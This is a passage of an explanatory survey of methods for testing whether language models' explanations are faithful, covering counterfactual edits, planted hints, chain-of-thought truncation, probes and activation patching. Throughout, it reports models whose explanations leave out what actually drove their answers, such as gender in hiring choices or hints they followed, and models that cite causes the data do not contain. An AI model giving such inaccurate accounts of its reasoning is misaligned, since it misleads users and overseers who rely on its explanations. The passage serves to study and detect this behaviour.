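Yang and colleagues automated such checks with 147 templates for physical laws. Their system turns a model's written solution into a program and runs about seven tests on it. Some check conserved quantities and other physical relations, some check whether the steps agree, and some change an input slightly to see whether the output responds correctly.

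The tests completely rejected 4.9% of the solutions that ran successfully and had correct answers. Passing a solution with a wrong answer was more common, at 15.8%. One solution to an electrical circuit problem passed every test but gave half the correct value for the final quantity. A missing factor of two does not change the units or the direction in which a result moves. Another solution, about a gas, lost almost half its marks only because it counted work done *on* the gas as positive, while the tests counted work done *by* the gas as positive.

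The researchers then used the tests to train three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and also rewarded the models for setting up each problem correctly. Qwen3-VL-8B's score on 120 physics problems rose from 30% to 48%, compared with 33% after training that rewarded only correct answers. This suggests that attention to the physics helps, but the scores count only final answers, so they do not measure how often the trained models still change the problem.

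A model could also change the facts in the checkout case. It might make the payment host's traffic look sufficient by assuming that the host sends half of the database's queries instead of the recorded 2%. The calculation could still be flawless, but comparing every number in the explanation with the record would reveal the error.

### Causes that the data do not contain

To check a cited fact, an investigator should find the record it came from and check that the value, unit, time and machine match. In the Waterloo study, about half of the models' traces cited an alert or record that did not exist. An explanation can also describe every record correctly but add a cause that none of them contains.

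*Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in 14,922 explanations of unusual days in students' lives. The 829 days came from three existing datasets from American universities, which measured students' activity, sleep and mood. On each day, one of these measures was well below the student's recent average. Three small models explained each day: Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) and GPT-5-nano. Because the models were small, the results are weak evidence of how often the strongest current models make these mistakes.

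Each model received three days of data, ending with the unusual day. The researchers varied how much information the data included. The smallest version contained only activity, sleep and mood, the next added information such as phone use, and the largest added context such as location or academic deadlines. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then answered 16 yes-or-no questions about whether each explanation went beyond the data. The score is the share of questions answered yes, so 0.15 means between two and three faults per explanation on average.

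The models' main fault was naming unsupported causes, such as stress or fatigue. Without strict instructions, they failed between 30% and 39% of the questions about causes, depending on the data set. They failed 23% to 26% of those about excessive certainty and 17% to 22% of those about states of mind or illness. They made almost no errors in the order of events. That is a much better result than the Waterloo study's, but this task was much easier because the models had only three days to keep in order and the prompt stated which one was last.

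Giving the models more evidence did not reliably improve their scores, where lower is better. From the least evidence to the most, the average score fell from 0.164 to 0.125 in the GLOBEM data set and from 0.165 to 0.102 in CollegeExperience, but barely changed in StudentLife (0.170 to 0.168). The improvement in GLOBEM came mostly from Llama, whose score fell from 0.123 to 0.016, while GPT-5-nano's rose from 0.193 to 0.215. Extra evidence, such as an assignment deadline, gives a model another possible cause to mention, even if nothing shows that the deadline kept the student awake.

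### Instructions to stay within the data

Zhu and colleagues also tested a stricter prompt that required the models to use only the listed evidence, propose no cause they could not trace to it, and treat missing values as missing. The models also had to separate observations from interpretations, express uncertainty when evidence was weak, and cite no cause from after the unusual day. The table shows the average scores without and then with these instructions.

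| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.121 → 0.066 | 0.054 → 0.042 | 0.090 → 0.060 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.170 → 0.148 | 0.155 → 0.127 | 0.137 → 0.128 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.214 → 0.080 | 0.207 → 0.080 | 0.200 → 0.082 |

The instructions removed about 60% of GPT-5-nano's faults but only 6% to 18% of Qwen's. With more evidence, they sometimes made Llama's score slightly worse, though it was already very low. The looser prompt also asked the models to separate observations from interpretations and point out weak evidence, so an ordinary user question might produce more faults than these figures show.

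A low score does not mean that an explanation is good, because a model that only repeats the measurements and offers no cause can score a perfect 0. Even a tentative guess such as "this may reflect stress" can count as an unsupported cause if nothing in the data points to stress. Such a guess is a smaller fault than a confident claim, and it could be useful to a student who knows what else happened that day.

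In the human check on the scoring, two of the researchers agreed 75% of the time on whether an explanation contained any fault, but they did not compare their labels with the judge model's. The results are therefore better evidence of which faults were common than of their exact rates.

The recorded data can also be physically impossible. One student's data listed 25.67 hours of sleep for a single day but marked the day as one of unusually poor sleep. GPT-5-nano described the figure as abnormal for that student and suggested causes. The 16 questions did not cover whether the measurement was possible. Anyone judging such an explanation should check that the data are physically possible before looking for a cause. Here, the most likely cause is a processing error.

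Some of the days may also have had no special cause. The researchers counted a day as unusual if it was at least one standard deviation below the student's average. If the measurements followed a normal distribution, about 16% of days would qualify.

### True causes that nobody recorded

An explanation can be true even if nobody recorded the cause it cites, so a lack of recorded evidence doesn't prove it false. For example, a student may have slept badly because of an argument with a friend, which no phone sensor would show. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the true cause often can't be determined from their data, and they measured only whether explanations stayed within the evidence.

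A claim without a record is unsupported but may still be true, so it makes sense to judge truth and support separately. The more likely it is that a true claim would have left a record, the more a missing record counts against it. If the shop's system logs 99% of setting changes and has no entry for a second change at 14:04, the odds that there was one fall to a hundredth of what they were before anyone checked the log. But if nothing in the building would have recorded a loose cable, the lack of a record leaves the odds of a loose cable unchanged.

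Zhu and colleagues suggest that explanations should separate what was observed, what is missing, what the data weakly suggest and what nobody can conclude from them. With only the four original records from the checkout failure, the labels would be:

| Label | Claim or gap |
|---|---|
| Observed | The database's delay rose to 200 milliseconds at 14:05 |
| Missing | The payment host's memory readings before the alert |
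| Weakly suggested | The payment host had a memory leak, judging by the memory alert |
| Cannot be concluded | The leak slowed the database |

An unrecorded cause, such as a loose cable, also belongs in the last row. The label should also say what evidence would support it, such as a count of lost messages on the network equipment, so that somebody can check.

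## Testing whether a model names what influenced its answer

The shop's model also wrote that it had picked the payment host because the memory alert was the most severe. The shop can't check that claim against its records, but it can lower the alert's severity in the input and ask again. This is much easier than replaying a database failure, because anyone with access to a model can ask it the same question hundreds of times with one fact changed.

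Suppose a company asks a model whether to interview job applicants, and why. One applicant is a woman whose CV lists basic SQL, a language for querying databases. The model says yes to her in 40% of runs and, whatever it decides, its explanation cites only her SQL. To test the explanation, the company would:

1. List the facts in the application that could matter.
2. Write a version that changes one of them and keeps the rest.
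3. Give the model each version many times and record how often it says yes.
4. Record how often its explanations cite each fact as a reason.
5. Compare the shifts with the citations.

| Change | Chance of a yes | Shift | Explanations citing this fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | | |
| Gender, from woman to man | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0% |
| Skill, from basic to advanced SQL | 0.42 | 0.02 | 100% |

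In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) call an explanation incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites one that didn't. The explanation here is incomplete and close to unsound. Testing only the skill would have shown the company that SQL hardly matters, but not what does, so it is important to also test facts that the explanation leaves out.

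### Choosing an edit and checking its side effects

An edit can replace a fact or remove it. Replacing "woman" with "man" shows whether the model treats the two differently, while removing the applicant's gender measures the effect of including it. Removal can also make the application look incomplete, which may change the model's answer.

The result also depends on how much the test changes the input. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, had models rate the risk of prompts and rank the three factors that most influenced the rating. When the researchers swapped a risky passage for another of the same kind, the rating changed about 31% of the time, whether the model had ranked that factor first or third. When they made the replacement as different as possible, the rating changed 71% of the time for the top-ranked factor. The milder edit alone would have suggested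 that a factor's rank was unrelated to its influence on the rating.

Edits often change more than intended. A new first name can suggest a different age or nationality as well as a different gender. Changing only the pronouns might make the description implausible, such as a man who captained a women's football team. Researchers usually have a helper model write the edits, which can introduce mistakes. The model that Luo and colleagues used often mixed up which answer option referred to which person, so they renamed the people "Person 1" and "Person 2".

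Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that even removing a comma can change a model's output, and that tests of faithfulness rarely measure this sensitivity separately. The company should therefore include some edits that ought to make no difference, such as a new house number. If those edits move the chance of a yes by 0.05, the shift of 0.02 for the skill is too small to be evidence that the skill influenced the answer, but the shift of 0.25 for gender is still large enough.

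As with the but-for test, removing a fact that matters may produce no shift if another fact is enough on its own. If either SQL or a database certificate would be enough, the company would have to remove both together to see a shift.

### How many runs to make

Models can answer the same question differently each time, so the measured shift is uncertain. With n runs of each version, the 95% margin of error is about

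1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of a yes before and after the edit. With 50 runs of each version, the shift for gender is 0.25 ± 0.19. With 200 runs it is 0.25 ± 0.09, and the shift for the skill is 0.02 ± 0.10. That is enough to conclude that gender matters more. Showing that the skill has any effect at all would take about 4,600 runs of each version.

Another option is to exclude medium-sized effects. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used only 30 responses per prompt. They counted an edit as changing the model's behaviour if it moved the rate of that behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moved the rate by 15 points or less. They left out edits with effects in between.

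Shifts in probability are hard to compare between applicants, because someone whose chance is already 90% has little room to rise. Log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), avoid this problem. For gender the shift is

log(0.65/0.35) − log(0.40/0.60) ≈ 1.02

The same push would raise a probability of 0.90 only to 0.96. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a suggested answer shifted the answers of three small models, using 200 or 500 runs per condition. The average shift in log-odds was about the same for any starting probability between 0.10 and 0.90.

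### What an explanation implies

Someone also has to decide which facts an explanation gives as reasons. "She is a woman with basic SQL" mentions gender without giving it as a reason, and "her gender played no part" denies its influence. A search for the word "gender" or "woman" would wrongly count both as citing gender as a reason. "She wouldn't suit the team" is hard to classify because it could refer to almost anything.

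When a model's explanation leaves out a fact, testers usually treat the omission as a claim that the fact had no influence. This is fair only if the model was supposed to give all its reasons, so the company should ask for all of them. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that asking for an explanation can affect the decision itself, so the company should make the same request in every run.

An explanation also implies how the model would treat other applicants. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures this by having a second model predict the first one's answers to related questions, with and without its explanation:

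gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 76%, the gain is 0.2. The study found that explanations helped for every model it tested. But Luo and colleagues measured gains of −0.08 and −0.19 for two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer, though only the second was clearly below zero. An explanation that omits the hint can mislead anyone trying to predict how the model would answer without the hint.

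The company could also ask the model to edit the CV until the model would reverse its decision, then submit the edited CV in a separate conversation. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used this check and found that the results depended on the model and the task. According to *LLMs Don’t Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), models usually make far larger edits than necessary. When asked for the smallest edit that would work, they typically change too little to reverse the decision.

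### Social bias and medical questions

In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton, Ness and colleagues automated the whole procedure. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70% of runs. Its explanations often cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

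In the main experiments, GPT-4o served as the helper model. It listed the concepts in each question, such as "the wealth status of the individuals", and rewrote the question with one concept replaced or removed. The model under test answered each version 50 times. The researchers defined a concept's effect as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers after and before the edit, averaged over the edits:

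effect = Σ P(answer after) × log(P(answer after) / P(answer before))

This measure weights large shifts heavily. In the hiring example, the shift in probability is about 12 times as large for gender as for the skill, but the measured effect is about 150 times as large (0.127 compared with 0.0008).

GPT-4o also judged how often the explanations treated each concept as influential. A question's faithfulness score, which ranges from −1 to 1, is the correlation between the concepts' effects and these citation rates. Correlation ignores how often concepts are cited overall, so the company's model would score 1 even if it cited gender in only 2% of explanations and the skill in none.

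Fifty runs give a noisy estimate of each effect, so Matton and colleagues estimated all the effects together with a Bayesian hierarchical model. They assumed that concepts of the same kind, such as those about identity, have effects of similar size throughout a dataset, though the direction may vary. The model therefore pulls uncertain estimates towards what is typical for that kind of concept. This makes better use of a small number of runs, but it can understate an effect that is large in only one question. They pooled the faithfulness scores similarly. The table gives the average scores with 90% credible intervals.

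| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

Each column covers only 30 questions, and the intervals overlap so much that GPT-3.5's lead may be luck. The individual questions are more informative. In one, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, and the rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The models were asked which man is generally incompetent. All three almost always answered that this was undetermined, and the two GPT models explained that the question was ambiguous. But when GPT-4o removed the men's wealth from the question, both GPT models often picked the man asking for help, though his behaviour was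 no better evidence than before. The mention of wealth had made them cautious, probably because of safety training, but their explanations didn't mention this.

Swapping the men's wealth also revealed a bias. GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to pick the man asking for help when he was the rich one, the opposite of the usual stereotype.

In one medical question, the model must choose long-term treatment for a 19-year-old cheerleader who has collapsed and denies being underweight. Claude never cited her mental state on arrival in its explanations, although this had the largest effect on its answer (0.32). It almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, whose effects were 0.10 or less. In the medical questions, the researchers removed facts rather than changing them, because it is hard to say what a small change in a clinical value should do. Some of the measured effects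 may therefore be reactions to missing information.

### Citing what matters and leaving out what doesn't

An older test inserts a word into a question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that word. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Camburu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model could pass every time by repeating the whole question as its explanation. The paper proposes measuring instead whether explanations mention inserted words more often when those words have more influence on the answer.

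Suppose 100 insertions change a model's answer 20 times. Here are two possible models:

| | Talkative model | Selective model |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions among the 20 words that changed the answer | 16 (80%) | 12 (60%) |
| Mentions among the 80 words that did not | 64 (80%) | 8 (10%) |
| Correlation between mention and influence | 0 | 0.5 |

The talkative model does better on the older test, but its mentions give no information about which words mattered.

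The 2024 measure also accounts for how far the answer moved, measured as half the sum of the absolute changes in the answers' probabilities. For the applicant's gender, that is 0.25. Results from Llama 2 70B show why the correlation is needed. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, the model's explanations mentioned 76% of the words that changed its answer, but the correlation was only 0.08 because the explanations mentioned most of the other words too. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 71% and 0.41.

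A year later, *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) simplified the measure so that it records only whether the answer changed, as in the table above. The study applied it to 62 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones in the same family.

The models formed 31 pairs, each with one version trained to follow instructions and one not. Neither kind was consistently more faithful. Much of the difference came from length, since a longer explanation mentions more words that mattered and more that did not. A fair comparison needs the rates at which explanations mention each kind of word, or several explanations of different lengths from each model.

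Siegel and colleagues also warn that larger models may score well without reporting how they reached their answers. If a question has one natural solution, a capable model will probably use it, and an explanation that merely sounds right will cite the same facts the model used. Questions that can be solved in several ways would be a better test.

Pawar and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on matching clients with financial advisers and on rating risky prompts. They compared each model's ranking of its three cited factors with how often changing each factor changed the answer. The correlation averaged 0.35 for advisers and 0.43 for risk ratings. In 58% of the adviser choices, at least one uncited factor had more influence than the weakest cited one. Chance probably accounts for part of the 58%, because the strongest of 15 uncited factors was compared with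 the weakest of three cited ones, with three runs for each factor.

Another test measured whether a factor was sufficient by keeping it and masking the client's other details. By this measure, GPT-5.4 omitted a stronger factor in 76% of adviser choices when run without reasoning and in 40% at its highest reasoning setting.

### Planting a hint

Many tests add a fact whose influence is easy to detect. This approach goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Turpin and colleagues (2023). According to *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* by Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), Turpin and colleagues suggested an answer to the model, or showed it worked examples in which the right answer was always A. They counted a reasoning trace as unfaithful if this changed the model's answer and the trace left this out. On the questions that Matton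 and colleagues later adapted, they also found traces that omitted the influence of social stereotypes.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning models, which write a long trace before answering. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), their main result was that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Some answers would have switched to the hinted option by chance, and a model shouldn't be expected to credit the hint for those, so Chen and colleagues divided the acknowledgement rate by an estimate of the share of switches that the hint caused. For example, if the hint caused 75% of the switches, a raw rate of 30% becomes 40%.

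Young repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, excluding a few where the only hint was the order of the options. Young ran each version once and did not correct for answers that switched by chance. Young used two methods to check whether the trace acknowledged the hint. In the first, a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second counted any trace containing certain key phrases as acknowledging the hint and sent the rest to three other judge models.

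| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Key phrases, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

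The gap for the professor hint is large because nearly every trace mentioned the professor, but Sonnet often judged that the stated reasoning did not rely on the professor's opinion. Young found an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the reasons include more explicit hints and a broader standard for acknowledgement. An acknowledgement rate is therefore hard to interpret without the wording of the hints and the judge's instructions.

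By Sonnet's count, the rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had almost no relation to model size. In September 2026, Luo and colleagues reported corrected rates of 22.5% for Qwen3.5-9B and 12% for Gemma-4-12B with casual hints, such as a user saying which option they liked.

Final answers acknowledge hints much less often than traces do. In Young's keyword count, 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) found a similar gap in Qwen3-8B. When the hint drove the answer, the full output acknowledged it more than 90% of the time, while the final answer did so 24% to 41% of the time. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the same gap would appear if final answers gave only a letter.

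Changing a hint can also test the reason a model gives for following it. The small models that Guo and colleagues tested followed a suggestion from "my dog" about as readily as one from "my friend". If such a model writes that it trusted the friend's knowledge, a good way to check is to replace "my friend" with "my dog" and see whether the model still follows the suggestion.

Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may not recognise a hint such as "the answer is always A", and nobody should expect it to report a hint it didn't recognise. Karvonen and colleagues add that planted hints cover a narrow range of behaviour. They looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to ordinary prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that some code would produce in 26 of 30 responses. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min",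 although "max" was not the highest number the code could produce. After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 responses.

### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that these tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. The tests only compare a model's outputs with one another, while a faithful explanation reflects the process inside the model. A model might produce its answers and its explanations by separate internal processes whose outputs happen to agree. When they ran several existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, the results differed widely between tests.

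Parcalabescu and Frank's measure, CC-SHAP, needs no specially written edits. It hides random sets of words in the input and calculates how much each word contributes to the answer, then does the same for the explanation. If "woman" contributes heavily to the model's decision but hardly at all to its explanation, the score is low. They regard this as another measure of self-consistency, though one closer to the model's workings. Admoni, Amir and colleagues made such comparisons on a large scale in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* and report that the features behind an answer often differ from those its explanation emphasises.

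How strong the objection is depends on what the explanation claims. "Your gender lowered your chances" is a claim about how the input affects the output, and editing the CV measures that effect. "I weighed your skills against the needs of the job" describes a process, which no edit to the CV can confirm. Edits to the reasoning text or to the model's internal activity come closer to confirming it. The company can therefore use input edits to catch hidden discrimination, but a good score would not prove that the model reasons the way its explanation describes.

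In *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) argue that tests with planted hints detect only the influences that someone thought to plant, and that measures such as CC-SHAP do not assess what the explanation says. They instead ask whether an explanation contains enough information to account for the model's output.

The older version of this test keeps only the words that the explanation selects. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the formula:

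loss = chance of the original answer with the full input − its chance with only the selected words

If the model rejects the applicant 60% of the time but rejects a CV that lists only basic SQL 35% of the time, the loss is the difference, 0.25. A lower loss is better.

An explanation in free text may not single out any words in the input, so Nguyen and colleagues consider other inputs that could have received the same explanation. They prove that the result can depend on which inputs those are. Suppose a model rejects women with only basic SQL but accepts men with the same skill. "The applicant has only basic SQL" is enough to predict its decisions if all the applicants are women, but not if some are men.

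Nguyen and colleagues give the model its explanation, have it write other inputs that the explanation would fit, and compare its answers to those inputs with its original answer. They found that explanations were generally insufficient even under these favourable conditions, and that larger or more accurate models did little better.

This method can also miss part of a model's behavior. If the company's model associated "basic SQL" only with women, the company couldn't tell from the alternative applications that the model treats men differently. The company could avoid this by using real applications from men and women with basic SQL.

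## Testing whether the written reasoning steps produced the answer

Suppose someone asks a model how many pens there are in six boxes, each with three red pens and four blue ones. The model writes two steps and then answers 42:

1. Each box holds 3 + 4 = 7 pens.
2. Six boxes hold 6 × 7 = 42 pens.

The steps come before the answer on the page, so they pass the test of time order. But it would be the post hoc fallacy to conclude from this that they produced the answer, because the model may have settled on 42 before it wrote anything. At least two causal graphs fit the same text:

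question → steps → answer

steps ← question → answer

In the second graph, the question causes both the steps and the answer, so the steps are related to the answer as the barometer is to the storm. An early answer inside the model may even have shaped the steps, which would reverse the causal direction that the trace suggests. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that nobody can tell from the text alone whether the model needed its trace. Testing this requires changing the steps and seeing whether the answer changes.

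### Turning 42 into 48

A tester can change the 7 in the first step to an 8, delete everything after that step and let the model continue. A model that relies on the step should now answer 6 × 8 = 48. Without the deletion, the model could copy 42 from the second step.

If the answer becomes 48, the model used the changed step. This is good evidence that it also used the original step, as long as it rarely answers 48 when the trace is unedited.

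If the answer stays 42, the result is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the step and worked from the question. It may have read the step and corrected 3 + 4 = 8 to 7. Or it may have two ways of computing the answer and have used the second when the edit blocked the first. A remark such as "wait, that should be 7" suggests correction, but a continuation that multiplies 6 by 7 without comment fits all three possibilities.

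If the answer becomes a third number, such as 45, the edit affected the output, but this doesn't show that the model used the 8. It might have used the 8 and then multiplied wrongly, which reading the continuation may reveal.

### Cutting traces short and adding mistakes

These tests go back to Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 reasoning traces for each question, averaging four sentences each. In one test, they cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and asked the model to answer immediately. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the first model continued the reasoning from that point.

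The table shows five of the eight sets. Each of the two scores is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the cut or the mistake could fall.

| Questions | Trace cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exam subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
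| Harder school science (ARC) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| Easier school science (ARC) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The traces mattered most on questions that the model often got wrong without them. They made almost no difference on the easier science questions. A trace can also affect an answer without improving it, as on the logic questions, where accuracy barely rose.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced whole traces with rows of dots. The model was no more accurate than when it answered without a trace, so the extra computing time did not explain why traces helped. Rewording the traces left accuracy about the same, so their exact wording probably did not carry hidden information that helped the model answer.

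Larger models relied on their traces less. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, reliance fell as the models grew and as the sums got easier. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model needs a trace less when it can already predict the answer. They acknowledge that they had no separate way to see how the model reached its answers.

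### What models do with a wrong step

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) ran the test from the pens example on a large scale. They took traces that had led to correct answers, changed one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. A judge model then sorted the results. The table covers 21,238 continuations by Gemma 2 9B.

| Questions | Accuracy before any edit | Ignored the error | Corrected it | Gave a wrong answer |
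|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Exam subjects (MMLU) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The edits changed numbers for the mathematics questions and statements for the other two sets, so the type of edit might have caused the difference. Jia and Mu checked this by swapping the edits. Changing statements led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of cases in school mathematics, while changing numbers did so in 64.5% on a hard arithmetic task. Difficulty therefore mattered much more than the type of edit.

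The distinction between ignoring an error and correcting it is unreliable. Across four versions of the judge's instructions, the share of recovered answers labelled as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%. But two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed completely on which ones had followed the error.

Even so, the inserted error may not have caused a wrong answer, because a model can fail a hard question for other reasons. The wrong continuations repeated the inserted wording more often than the ones that ignored the error, which suggests that many had followed it. But in one group of continuations on hard questions, all marked by a simple keyword rule as following the error, the two readers judged that 40% had ignored it. Predicting a specific wrong answer, such as 48, avoids much of this doubt.

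Models trained to reason may respond differently to inserted errors. In a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the errors led to wrong answers less often, and the judge found more corrections. An unchanged answer from such a model is weak evidence that it did not use the step, because it may have corrected the error.

### Answers settled before the trace ends

Cutting the trace at every sentence also shows when an answer settles. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) did this with three reasoning models, keeping only traces that had clearly helped. A single sentence usually turned an uncertain model into a confident one. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Gemma 4 26B's answer often settled after 13% to 23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b's after 43% to 68%.

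They then changed numbers before or after that point in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics. With a fifth of the numbers changed, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the changes came before the point and 95% when they came after it. With half changed, the figures were 27% and 72%. The runs with early changes also lacked the later steps, which might have corrected some of the errors. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later steps have little or no influence, but changing half the numbers in those steps still altered 28% of the answers. In some of those cases, the model may only have copied an altered final number.

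Researchers can also find an early answer with a probe, a small program trained to predict something, here the final answer, from the numbers that the model computes as it works. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with a judge model that read only the text. On the exam questions in MMLU, probes could predict the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B long before the judge could. On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek-R1's probe and the judge improved at nearly the same rate over the course of the trace, but some of the gap between probe and judge remained for GPT-OSS.

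The early signal can also affect what the model does. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found that, before a model had written any reasoning, a probe could sometimes predict whether it would use a tool. When they pushed the model's internal numbers in the opposite direction, its decision changed in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The model then often wrote reasoning that justified the new decision, which suggests that the decision shaped the reasoning in those cases.

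A probe's success alone doesn't show that the model's answer is final. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) warns that a probe may find an answer that the model would not yet give, and later steps may still change it. If a probe finds 42 early in the pens trace, the tester should also stop the trace there and ask the model for its answer.

### Swapping internal activity between runs

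Activation patching changes the model's internal activity but leaves the written step alone. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. Every layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, called its activations, and the model uses these to process later tokens. To patch the pens trace, a tester would:

1. Change the question to four red pens per box, so that the model writes 8 in its first step.
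2. Save one layer's activations at that 8.
3. Run the original question again and, where the model has written 7, replace the same layer's activations with the saved ones.
4. Let the model continue, and see whether it answers 48.

The page still shows a 7, so the model has no false sum in front of it to notice and correct. If it answers 48, information about the 8 must have travelled from that place to the answer. The size of the effect is

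effect = P(48 with the patch) − P(48 without it)

If the patch raises the chance of 48 from 1% to 81%, the effect is 0.80.

The second run should use an input that still makes sense. Some researchers add random noise to the input, but this can break the model's understanding of the task when the aim is only to change one fact. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) found that noise left a small Gemma model undecided between two answers, while replacing words reversed its choice. Testing every part of a model also takes a lot of computation, because each part needs a separate run (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

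### How often a patched step gives the predicted answer

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (September 2026), Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane compared patching with text editing on the same questions. They wrote facts of the form "the r of X is Y" with invented names, so a model could not know the answers from its training. Each of the 250 questions required following a chain of two to six facts and writing down the name reached at each step.

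For every step, they wrote a version of the question in which one fact led to a different name and so to a different final answer. They counted a step as used only if patching it produced that different answer, which they call flip-to-target. In the pens example, an answer of 48 would count, but 45 would not. They tested only correct, properly formatted runs, which left 224 for Qwen3-4B and 120 for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

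| Change | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the step | 76.9% | 54.8% |
| Editing the step in the text | 88.2% | 67.6% |

Several controls support the result for the larger model. Patching a random place in the trace produced the predicted answer only about 11% of the time, and patching after the model had answered never did. Patching the original fact in the question, on which the answer had to depend, produced it 83% of the time, which is the most the method could be expected to achieve. By these figures, patching the step achieved about 93% of that maximum, although the paper gives 96%.

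Both tests covered 851 steps in Qwen3-4B. In 111 of them, only the text edit produced the predicted answer, and in 14, only the patch did. The text edit therefore produced it in 97 more steps, a gap of 11.4 percentage points. The gap was 20.2 points on chains of two facts and 6.6 on chains of six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much a model relies on its steps, most of all on easy questions, and recommend treating its results as an upper limit.

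That is sensible advice, but patching may also understate the reliance. It failed 17% of the time even on facts that the answer depended on. The patch changed only one layer, whereas a text edit changes what every layer receives. Some of the gap between the two results may reflect the weaker intervention, and the true figure could lie between them.

The smaller model's result fell from 68% on chains of two facts to 30% on chains of six, while the larger model's stayed between 75% and 79%. Jia and Mu instead found more reliance on harder questions, perhaps because they counted results differently. A weak model may use the changed step but make a later mistake and miss the predicted answer. Jia and Mu would count that run as following the error, but it would not meet the flip-to-target standard. The tasks were artificial and the models small, so these percentages may not apply to a long trace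 about a failed checkout.

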